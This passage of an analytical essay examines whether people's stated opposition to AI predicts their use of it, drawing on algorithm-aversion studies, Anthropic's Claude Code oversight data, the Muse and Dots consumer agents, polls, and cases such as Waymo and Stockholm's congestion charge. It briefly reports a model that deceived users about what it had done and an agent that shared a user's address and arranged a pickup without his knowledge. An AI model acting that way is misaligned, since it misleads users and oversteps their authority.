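The trend over time is stronger. The average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards, the latest of which appeared in 2023. But the more recent studies also give reason not to infer what people will do from what they think of AI. People no longer favoured humans in their thoughts, such as judgements of competence (d = 0.02), but they still did in their feelings (−0.17) and, by about as much, in their behaviour, including intentions (−0.19). They had apparently come to see AI as no less competent than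 humans but were still less willing to use it.

### How far the results can be reconciled

If people said they rejected AI but accepted it in practice, their behaviour would be consistently more favourable to AI than their attitudes. The *Psychological Bulletin* review finds that where people like AI, their behaviour is less favourable than their attitudes. The review of bystanders and decision-makers finds a preference for humans mainly among those who have to decide. In Zehnle and colleagues' comparison, studies that measured actual behaviour had results more favourable to AI than studies that did not, but the difference is too imprecise to settle the question.

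Behaviour may be less extreme than attitudes in both directions. When people think well of AI, they would use it less than their opinions suggest, as the *Psychological Bulletin* review finds. When they think badly of it, they would avoid it less than their opinions suggest, which would explain why Zehnle and colleagues' averages are −0.14 for actual behaviour and −0.23 for everything else. This pattern would also explain why forecasters' preferences and readers' ratings had so little effect on what they did. The explanation is a conjecture, partly because the difference in averages may be due to chance. It also doesn't explain why decision-makers would have a preference that bystanders lack.

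Some of the remaining conflict arises because researchers measure different outcomes. A man with a sore knee may read two exercise plans, one from a physiotherapist and one from an AI, and rate them equally good. He may still choose to follow the physiotherapist's, because he is the one who will be hurt if it is wrong. He may then add a sensible stretch from the AI's plan to his routine. These responses don't contradict each other. Bystander studies measure something like his rating, choice experiments measure which plan he chooses, and advice-taking experiments measure whether he adds the stretch.

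In *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl argue that researchers lack a shared understanding of what "aversion" and "appreciation" mean and how to measure them. They describe aversion as rejecting algorithms' decisions more often than humans' decisions, and appreciation as preferring algorithms' advice to humans' advice. The same person could easily show both, for example by welcoming an algorithm's estimate of what her house is worth but refusing to let it set the selling price.

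In Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, aversion to algorithms disappeared when the human alternative was not an expert. This helps to explain why people favoured algorithms in many advice experiments, where the human was rarely an expert, but prefer humans in polls. Schaap and Bosse add that some studies describe the human's expertise in more detail than the algorithm's, which biases the comparison towards the human.

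Comparing AI and a human side by side also seems to make people favour the human. Aversion to AI was twice as large when participants responded to both, and the *Psychological Bulletin* review likewise found more appreciation of AI when each participant saw only one. Many polls ask for a side-by-side comparison, but a person using an app often sees only the AI and may never think about who else could have done the job. Poll majorities may therefore overstate how much people will object to a system already in place, and understate how much they would object if reminded of the alternative.

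The results also differ by task in much the same way as the polls. Zehnle and colleagues report averages of −0.45 for law and public safety and −0.40 for social welfare, but only −0.12 for operations and management. Poll respondents are likewise more resistant to AI in parole decisions than in everyday tasks. Most of the studies did not measure actual behaviour, so this is largely agreement between two kinds of stated preference. Still, it suggests that the polls reflect a real ordering of tasks, even if they do not reliably measure the level of acceptance.

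Differences in task, comparison and outcome measure can explain many of the contradictions, but not yet all of them, because researchers have rarely varied one while keeping the other two the same. A useful experiment would ask people to rate, choose between and use advice from AI and from an equally qualified human on a single task, with the same money at stake each time.

### Authority without supervision

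How much the AI does on its own may be the most important factor in predicting a lasting arrangement. Zehnle and colleagues found no clear aversion to AI with limited autonomy, but a definite preference for humans over AI with extensive autonomy. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* responded similarly when they considered new tasks. They declined to use any of the AI advisers in 12% of cases when the AI would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft something for them, and 38% when it would act.

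The finding that people use advice regardless of its source may not apply when they hand over the decision itself. A forecaster who uses an AI's advice despite preferring human advisers can still reject any advice that looks wrong. If she hands over the forecast, her opinion of the source may be all she has to go on, so her stated preference might predict her behaviour much better.

There is little direct evidence on whether stated preferences match behaviour. Of the 440 results in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, at most 21 are field results involving a highly autonomous AI. Long studies are also unusual. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, 401 people made financial predictions outside the laboratory for 18 days, and they tended to use an algorithm's advice less when it was inaccurate. They had time to learn from experience, but they were only taking advice from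 the algorithm, not handing decisions over to it.

None of these studies or reviews tests whether people will leave an AI in charge, unsupervised, for months or years. A direct test would ask people whether they would let an AI manage their household bills without review, then give a random half of them such a system for a year. A human bookkeeper would be available at a known price, and the researchers would record who switched. If most of those who had said "never" kept the AI after a few expensive mistakes, their answers would have predicted their behaviour poorly. If they switched at the first missed payment, their answers would have been accurate, no matter how much AI advice they had taken in the meantime.

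## Records of how people use AI agents

Companies that run AI agents can observe whether people relax their supervision over hundreds of sessions of real work, which short experiments cannot do. In the most detailed record so far, programmers approve fewer actions one by one as they gain experience, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Millions of people have signed up for the consumer agents that launched in autumn 2026, which still ask before they spend money. These records are better evidence of which decisions willing users will hand over when they can take them back than of what the public would accept.

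### Programmers and Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. Some of the data is from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands for its user. Anthropic could follow these sessions from start to finish. The rest is from its public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their products. There the researchers saw only separate "tool calls", single actions such as running a program or sending a message.

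By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. On the four-step ladder, full automatic approval moves the AI from acting after approval to acting while a person can stop it, or to deciding without review if nobody is watching.

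People made this choice in their actual work, though most Americans told YouGov they would never make it. But heavy users of Claude Code are far from representative of Americans. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day, including weekends.

The rise may also partly reflect who kept using the product. If cautious users are more likely to stop after 100 sessions, the share of automatically approved sessions will rise even if nobody changes their habits. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to growing trust, but notes that some users may just be adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Even at 750 sessions, more than half of sessions still involved some manual approval, unless the share reported as "over 40%" was in fact 50% or more.

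The longest unattended runs of Claude Code grew longer between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

Anthropic notes that the longest runs lengthened smoothly, without jumps when it released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. These runs then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users may have brought shorter tasks. Run length is an imperfect measure of delegated authority, because a faster model can do the same job with the same freedom in less time.

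### Whether control shrank or changed form

Anthropic leans towards the view that experienced users of Claude Code are exercising control differently rather than giving it up, because they interrupt the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of its runs, while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a login page. As a beginner, she approves 30 commands one at a time and never needs to interrupt, because she can refuse any of them. A few months later, she lets the agent run and stops it when she sees it rewriting the wrong file. This is too late to prevent the first bad edit, but she can undo it and prevent more. If most experienced users work like this, they have kept a good deal of control.

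However, the two averages don't show that the same people do both. Suppose 40% of runs use automatic approval and nobody interrupts them, while users interrupt 15% of the remaining runs. The overall rate would be 9% (0.6 × 15%), the same as if everyone had been watching equally closely, even though the people who stopped approving actions had stopped supervising altogether.

Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users made 32% to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input whatever the user's attitude to control.

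How much control people lose by turning off approvals depends on how carefully they were approving. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests. Careless users could produce that rate, but so could careful users of an agent that is usually right. If the users were careless, they lose little control by switching to automatic approval. If they were careful, they would have refused about 14 of every 200 actions, and somebody now has to notice those 14 while the agent is working or afterwards.

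Counting interruptions doesn't show how often people should have stepped in. A better test would be to plant harmless but obviously wrong actions in real sessions, then compare how many get past beginners who approve each step with how many get past experienced users who only watch.

Some of the remaining control depends on the agent. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. A user who relies on these questions trusts the agent to recognise which decisions she would want to make. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

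In the API data, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. This figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a human where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). One reason is that approving every step gets harder as the number of steps grows. If agents take on longer jobs, people could approve each step less often even if they want control as much as before.

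Anthropic sells both products, and it concludes from the study that rules requiring humans to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The idea that control has changed form rather than shrunk suits that conclusion. But Anthropic also published most of the facts one would use to argue against it, and nobody outside the company could have collected this data.

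### What Muse and Dots may do

Programmers can usually test an agent's work before anyone depends on it. Consumer agents handle people's money, messages and appointments, where mistakes can be harder to catch. The two most prominent consumer agents in late 2026 are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

Meta announced its AI agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Users can connect it to their email, calendar and health information (Albergotti, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, 2026), and it can order groceries or call customer service for them (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). Muse draws up a plan for a task and carries it out once the user authorises it. A separate agent, Sentinel, helps to block actions the user has not approved (Schenck, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026).

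Users give Muse permission for different actions separately, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. A user can let Muse read email without letting it send any. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, but it logs its actions, and the user can take over its browser or stop the task.

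OpenAI launched its Dots AI agents three weeks after Meta launched Muse, and only paying customers could use them. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. In November, OpenAI gave Dots a way to pay, with a security check on every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and total, picks a card and confirms with something like a fingerprint, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

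Both agents are on the second step of the ladder for purchases, where AI acts after approval. They are on the third step for searching, comparing and monitoring, since they work unattended but the user can stop them. Muse already requires approval for purchases, so a customer can use it and consistently tell a pollster that AI should never spend her money without asking.

The approval requirements may not last. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and that the eventual goal is for agents to have more control. Meta also has a financial reason to make buying easy, because it plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). If either company made approval optional, the share of users who turned it off would be much better evidence about delegation than the number who have signed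 up.

Approval at the checkout also protects users only against unwanted spending. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man named Matt Robb, who used Muse in September to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out his address and arranged a pickup without him realising that someone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on an authorisation he had already given, in which case he had delegated the decision without knowing it.

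### Use after the publicised failures

By the time Dots launched, OpenAI had repeatedly disclosed that agents misbehaved in testing. The day before the launch, it announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. *Meta Muse* (2026), from the French AI product review site Le Recul, reports that within three weeks of Muse's launch, a researcher had taken control of it remotely and Reuters had revealed that humans were making some of its phone calls.

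People kept signing up for Muse. Le Recul cites an estimate of 3.4 million downloads by the end of September from Sensor Tower, a company that sells data on apps. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by 9 November. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one person can download an app twice and another can use Muse without downloading it. But such a large increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in general were abandoning agents.

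The public evidence about Dots concerns their availability. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus subscription at no extra cost. Ortiz (2026) writes in *Dots opens up* that the launch had been generally well received and that, according to OpenAI, efficiency improvements made the expansion possible. A company would be less likely to expand a product that customers were abandoning, though it might do so to find new customers.

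These figures show no fall in use, but they could hardly have shown one. A running total of users need not go down when people lose interest. Both products also launched after the summer's incidents, so neither has an earlier level of use to compare with, and sign-ups might have grown faster without the bad publicity. Weekly active users would be more informative, as would the number of people who withdrew an agent's access to their email after reading about a failure. Anthropic's published figures for Claude Code stop in early 2026, but the company could check whether experienced users went back to manual approval after July.

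Even if use did not fall, that wouldn't show that people tolerate failures that affect them. Most of OpenAI's disclosures concerned agents in testing, and a customer whose own Dot has worked well may reasonably give more weight to that experience. People also learn much less from reading about someone else's agent than from watching a model make mistakes on their own paid task, as participants did in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

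### Reported use and reported comfort

Surveys that ask the same people about both use and comfort avoid comparing enthusiasts with the general public, but most come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Riskified and SEON, for example, sell fraud prevention to online businesses, so they benefit if retailers believe that AI shopping is common and risky.

| Survey | Reported use | Reported comfort |
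|---|---|---|
| Riskified, late 2025 | 13% had completed a purchase referred by an AI assistant | 70% at least somewhat comfortable with an agent buying for them |
| Riskified, 2026 | 61.5% had used AI to find products | 55% uncomfortable with an agent buying for them |
| SEON, November 2026 | 68% used an agent weekly | 50% uncomfortable with an agent using their card |

If SEON's percentages both refer to its whole sample, at least 18% of respondents (68 + 50 − 100) used an agent every week and were uncomfortable with one using their card. This group makes up between a quarter and three-quarters of the weekly users. The same calculation for Riskified's 2026 survey, which Russell describes in *Survey*, also gives at least a quarter of those who had used AI to find products.

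Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketers, found that 77.6% of the consumers it surveyed had used AI to shop in the past six months, mostly for research and finding the best price, but many were unwilling to let it spend money. These preferences don't conflict, since someone can ask an agent to find a cheap pair of boots and still want to enter the card number herself.

Riskified's late 2025 survey found the opposite gap. According to Ynetnews' *Most online shoppers now use AI, raising new fraud risks for retailers*, far more people said they were comfortable with an agent buying for them than had completed even a purchase that an AI assistant referred them to. At least 57% must have been comfortable without having made such a purchase. Polls may be especially likely to overstate people's readiness to delegate when the product barely exists yet.

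Comfort then seems to have fallen sharply. On 1 June, Digital Transactions (2026), a payments industry publication, compared the 70% with Riskified's newer result. If 55% were uncomfortable by then, at most 45% were comfortable. The fall came before the summer's agent failures, so those can't explain it. Perhaps people became more cautious as agents became available, but a drop of at least 25 points in about half a year may be due more to differences in the questions or samples.

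Wording seems to matter. *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*, from PYMNTS, another payments industry publisher, reports high interest in shopping agents among 2,299 US adults surveyed, but firm limits on payment. In Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, however, three-quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent that completes a purchase and pays on its own. Forrester sells research and advice to companies deciding what to build, and it was warning them about vendors' claims.

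Consumer Reports, a nonprofit with no such product to promote, got results closer to Forrester's in its *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026). Between 56% and 74% of Americans were at least somewhat uncomfortable with each of five possible uses of AI agents in finance, so fraud-prevention companies probably didn't invent the discomfort.

Estimates of use are at least as uncertain, because people disagree about what an agent is. EY, a consultancy that advises businesses on adopting AI, reported in 2026 that 16% of the people it surveyed had ever used AI that acts without human intervention. More than four times that share told SEON that they used an agent every week. The samples differ, but many of SEON's weekly users were probably thinking of something closer to a chatbot, or an agent that asks before acting. EY asked about something much closer to what poll respondents reject.

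### Why use is not consent

Someone who keeps using an agent for months, knowing its faults and free to stop, has accepted it in a fairly strong sense. A poll answer can't establish that much. But continued use shows only that this person accepts this agent on these terms, and usage totals include many people who had less choice or little to lose.

Early users chose to try an agent, so they may not be typical of other adults. The US and Canada have roughly 300 million adults, and Muse's 11 million users are fewer than one in 25 of them. Even if all of those users would happily let Muse run their finances, the other 96% of adults could still refuse. The next 11 million users may well be more cautious than the first. Some people who don't use an agent would like to, but can't use it where they shop, for example because Amazon barred Muse from its store.

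Many others use an agent because it is on by default. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as "enabled by default" on its Enterprise plan for large organisations. Ortiz reports that this will take effect on 13 January, after a free trial. From then on, a company will have Dots unless somebody there decides against them, and an employee may start using one because it has appeared in her workspace. Going along with the default is weak evidence of wanting it, as with automatic enrolment in retirement savings.

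By the same reasoning, the Claude Code result is more informative than most, because manual approval was the default and everyone who used automatic approval had overridden it. Their choice is reasonably good evidence that they preferred automatic approval for the task at hand. Beginners who left manual approval on may have wanted control, or may not have found the setting yet. If a developer made automatic approval the default, many more beginners would probably use it, even if their preferences were the same.

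Some people use AI because their job requires it, as 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey reported. Their employer may also choose the agent. A programmer who has to produce twice as much code as last year may approve an agent's actions automatically because she has no time to read them, and her usage record would look the same as that of a colleague who trusts the agent completely. Companies face similar pressure from competitors, so even the manager who imposed the agent may not have wanted it.

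Most current tasks also carry little risk. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its API sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls in a sample of nearly a million. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where people can run the code and see whether it works.

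There is little sign yet that users are moving from small decisions to large ones. PYMNTS (2026) found in February that the heaviest users of AI were using it for a wider range of tasks, but not dramatically more often for complex or high-stakes ones. Anthropic expects riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common, but notes that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take significant effort. A programmer who regrets an automatic approval can restore an earlier version of the file, but someone who lets an agent conduct a legal dispute may not find out for a year that it conceded the wrong point, and by then may be unable to undo it.

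## Earlier cases in which stated opposition met later use

AI agents are too new for anyone to know whether the people who object to them will come to accept them. Some older technologies and policies have longer records, and their outcomes varied widely. Stockholm's residents came to support a road charge that most of them had opposed, while Europeans kept opposing genetically modified food. Most Americans are still afraid of driverless cars, although the cars now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Internet users routinely hand over data that they say they want to protect.

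### Intentions and behaviour

Psychologists have long measured how well people's intentions predict what they do. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 across many kinds of behaviour, so differences in intention account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53²). But a correlation doesn't show how much behaviour would change if intentions did, since someone who already jogs every morning will also say that he intends to jog.

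In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that changed the intentions of one randomly chosen group and then compared its behaviour with a control group's. The groups differed by d = 0.66 in intention but only d = 0.36 in behaviour. If intention and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a random member of the first group had a stronger intention than a random control member about 68% of the time, but did more of the intended behaviour only about 60% of the time.

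The link was weaker when people had little control over the behaviour, when other people might react to it, and when it was something people tend to do out of habit. All three conditions apply to much AI use, such as an employee's daily use of an agent that her firm installed. So if a scandal turned people against AI agents, use would probably fall by less than their stated intentions suggested. People can sincerely intend to stop using something and then not get round to it, which isn't quite the same as hypothetical bias.

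However, these experiments concerned what people intended to do themselves. An opinion about how a country should govern AI is further from anything the respondent will do, so its effect on their behaviour could be even weaker. But politicians might act on that opinion, which would give it an effect that individual intentions don't have.

### Driverless cars

AAA, the American motoring association, has repeatedly asked US drivers how they feel about riding in a self-driving car. The figures below come from Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) and *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Teslarati (2024) and InsideEVs.

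| Year | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% |
| 2017 | 63% |
| 2019 | Over 70% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear of driverless cars has risen and fallen but not disappeared. In 2025, 13% of drivers said they would trust the car, and 26% were unsure. Other surveys also show little sign that people are warming to the technology. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that 19% of Americans told Gallup in October 2025 that they would own or lease a driverless car, the same as in 2018, while the share who thought such cars the safest option fell from 18% to 13%. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over that period but keener on systems that assist a human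 driver.

Over the same years, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, built a large robotaxi service. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that it now gives more than half a million rides a week. Its cars have no human driver, although remote staff can help when one gets into difficulty. By June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles without a driver, and Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance.

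The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund, got a similar result from a smaller dataset. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police were 68% less common overall, but only 35% less common in San Francisco.

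A good safety record and a popular service have therefore done little to improve public opinion. One reason is that few people have used the service. Half a million rides a week is roughly one for every 500 American adults. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't.

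Riders chose to ride, so they may have been comfortable beforehand. Comparing cities reduces this problem, because few people choose where to live based on whether robotaxis are available. In a 2026 poll reported by InsideEVs, 56% of women in Waymo's service areas and 69% of women elsewhere said the safety of driverless technology worried them more than harassment or assault by a human driver. That gap is much smaller than the one between riders and non-riders, though many of the women in the service areas had presumably never ridden in a robotaxi.

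Experience also seems to affect some attitudes and not others. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. Among people who had ridden in a self-driving car, 72% would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. But riders and non-riders were equally likely to want to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and to think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. Three in four respondents held each of these views.

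Passengers in a Waymo can't take manual control. If about 75% of riders want manual control and 72% are comfortable riding alone, then at least 47% want that control but are comfortable without it. This is some evidence that people will use a system that lacks the oversight they ask for in surveys, at least for a taxi ride.

People outside the car have less choice than passengers. Only 22% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents would be comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car, but pedestrians in Phoenix share the streets with these cars anyway. They have accepted the cars only in the sense of not resisting them. A company can build a large business from a willing minority, so Waymo's growth isn't evidence that the polls were wrong about everybody else.

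California's regulators can still withdraw permission they have given for driverless cars. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from freeways until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

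The ban is consistent with the safety record, because Waymo's figures for human drivers leave out freeways. But it means passengers have been choosing a service that a public agency limits and can restrict further within a week. That may be part of why they are willing to ride, but no survey has asked them how they would feel about a robotaxi the state couldn't stop.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

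Stockholm's congestion charge affected everyone who drove into the city centre, whereas few people have tried a driverless car. Eliasson (2014) traces how opinion of the charge changed in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*. In 2002 the city's mayor promised no road tolls. The Social Democrats then needed the Green party's support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a trial of congestion charges in return. In 2004, 43% of residents with an opinion said they would vote for the charges. After a bitter debate, that share had fallen to 34% just before the trial.

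The trial ran from January to July 2006. Drivers paid the equivalent of one or two euros each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22%, and queues became visibly shorter. By April, support had risen to 53%. The city switched the charges off when the trial ended and held a referendum in September, in which 53% voted to bring them back. Support reached 65% in late 2007 and 68% in 2011.

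Eliasson found little evidence that people came to support the charges because they saw them work. The share who believed the charges reduced congestion rose only slightly in 2006 and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2011, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charges had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid, it rose from 15% to 53%.

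Eliasson suggests that the charge stopped being a moral issue. Before the trial, people argued about freedom, fairness and a broken promise. Afterwards, the referendum gave the charges legitimacy, politicians promised the revenue to a new road, and people argued about prices and routes instead. Another possible explanation is status quo bias. People who resist any change would oppose the charges at first and later oppose removing them. If that is the main cause, an arrangement with AI could gain support simply by being in place for a few years.

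Stockholm also allows a rare direct comparison of stated and revealed preferences as forecasts. Before the trial, planners used a standard transport model, based on how people already travelled, to predict that traffic across the ring would fall by 16% during charging hours. It fell by about 20%. Drivers were much less accurate about their own behaviour, even afterwards. Their answers in 2006 implied that they had cut their car trips by 5% to 10%, when private trips had fallen by about 30%. But while past behaviour was a good guide to how people would travel, a model of drivers' costs and time savings could not have predicted how they would vote.

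The results depended heavily on when people were polled and when they voted. Had Stockholm voted in late 2005, before its trial, it would almost certainly have rejected the charges. Edinburgh voted before trying its proposed charge, and a clear majority rejected it, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport.

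Trying a charge doesn't always win people over, however. Börjesson's *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* compares Stockholm with Gothenburg, which introduced charges in 2013. Support in Gothenburg was 27% just before the charges began and rose afterward, but more than a year and a half later, 55% of voters still wanted to abolish them. Gothenburg had less congestion and more people who depended on their cars, and most residents lost more from the charges than they gained. The city kept the charges anyway because the revenue was paying for a large package of transport projects.

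Support for Stockholm's congestion charges rose above 70% by 2013, then fell to 60% in 2016, after the city raised the peak charge by 75% and extended the charges to a bypass. People who had accepted the original scheme had not agreed to these changes. Support for an AI agent could fall in the same way if its maker gradually lets it do more without asking.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

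Opponents of Stockholm's congestion charges lost their case after the public had tried the charges, while opponents of genetically modified food in Europe mostly won theirs before shoppers had much of it to try.

In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from genetically modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and priced lower than the ordinary kind. Shoppers bought well over a million cans. In 1998, a scientist claimed on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats, which set off a public scare. Sales of the purée fell, and by the end of 1999 it was no longer on the shelves. Around the same time, British supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

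Law reinforced what the shops had done. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and it has since required labels on food made from them. When it let member states ban cultivation in 2015, more than half did so. Public opinion didn't soften either. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, opponents of genetically modified food outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

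The polls were a good guide to what European governments and supermarkets would do. It is harder to judge how well they predicted what shoppers would do, because shoppers couldn't buy or refuse a product that no shop stocked. The purée sales suggest that plenty of people would have bought modified food if it had been cheaper and nobody had frightened them. But they also show that shoppers could change their minds quickly, and that what people bought in a calm year was a poor guide to what they would buy later.

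Europeans also eat a good deal of meat, milk and eggs from animals fed imported genetically modified soy, and the labelling rules don't cover these products. Many Europeans don't know about the soy, so eating these products shouldn't be counted as acceptance. For the same reason, records of AI use shouldn't be counted as acceptance when a bank or clinic uses AI without telling its customers.

### Online privacy

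People say they care about privacy but give away personal data for small conveniences, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. In a 2019 Pew survey, 79% of US adults were at least somewhat concerned about how companies used their data. Most of them presumably kept using search engines and social networks that collect it.

For *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker offered some MIT students a free pizza in exchange for their friends' email addresses. The offer worked about as well on students who said they cared about privacy as on the rest. This looks like a real inconsistency, because the same people expressed the concern and gave up the data.

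In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the law professor Daniel Solove argues that there is no paradox, because attitudes concern the value of privacy in general, while behaviour reflects a judgement about risk in a particular case. A woman who gives a shop her address for a delivery has not shown that she would let the shop sell that address. She may also be unable to find out what the shop will do with it, or to buy the item elsewhere on better privacy terms. By this argument, her behaviour is weak evidence of which privacy laws she would support.

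The pizza experiment is harder to explain in this way than the parcel, since nobody needed the pizza. But other experiments suggest that behaviour doesn't reveal a stable preference either. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that recorded them, and let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, giving up $2 for privacy, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one. How much shoppers seemed to value their privacy therefore depended on which card they were given first.

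For years, most iPhone users let apps track them across other companies' apps and websites, and the option to refuse was hard to find in the settings. In 2021 Apple made each app ask permission first, and early estimates suggested that most people refused. Their earlier behaviour had made them look indifferent to tracking, but it was mostly due to the lack of a simple way to refuse.

Of the four cases, this one probably has the most in common with AI agents so far. In both, people adopt one small convenience at a time, often on a company's default terms, and the harms tend to come later and be hard to trace. People's stated concern was a poor predictor of whether they would use the services, but a better predictor of what they would choose when asked plainly.

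### What separates the cases

The table sets out the main differences, with Gothenburg as a separate case because its charges resembled Stockholm's but met with a different response.

| Case | Could people try it first? | Could they leave it? | Could they see a benefit? | How could opponents act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | In some cities | Passengers could, pedestrians couldn't | Mainly passengers | Through state regulators |
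| Stockholm's charge | Yes, for seven months | Only by driving less | Yes, shorter queues | A referendum that politicians had promised to follow |
| Gothenburg's charge | Yes | Only by driving less | Little for most people | An advisory referendum |
| Modified food | Rarely | Yes, where it had a label | Little beyond a lower price | Through EU law and supermarkets |
| Online data collection | Yes | Only by giving up useful services | Yes, free services | Little until recent laws and Apple's prompt |

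People don't seem to need the freedom to opt out of something to come to support it. Stockholm's drivers couldn't opt out of the charge individually, though they could end it collectively, and a majority of even the most affected came to support it. Judging by Gothenburg, a visible benefit seems to matter more, although Eliasson's finding about beliefs makes it hard to say exactly how. A visible benefit isn't enough to remove opposition, since people enjoy free online services and still object to the data collection that pays for them.

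Whether opponents have an institution they can use matters more to whether they change the outcome than to whether their opposition lasts. European governments and supermarkets were afraid to ignore consumers, so consumers' opinions became policy. Similar majorities of internet users had no comparable institution for a long time. For AI, polls should therefore be a better guide than records of use where a legislature or regulator decides, and the reverse should hold where people adopt products one by one. This is only a plausible reading of the cases, since there are just five rows and they differ in many ways.

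The cases that people remember are also a biased sample. Stockholm is famous because opposition faded there. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) mentions unsuccessful attempts to introduce charges in New York, Manchester, Copenhagen and Edinburgh. New York introduced one in 2025, but if a city gives up, researchers can't observe whether support rises after a charge begins. Suppose 20 cities propose a charge, 10 introduce it, and residents come to support it in 8 of those. Someone who studied only the cities with charges would conclude that opposition fades 80% of the time. But if the other 10 cities gave up because their residents were more firmly opposed, the true figure for all 20 might be closer to 40%.

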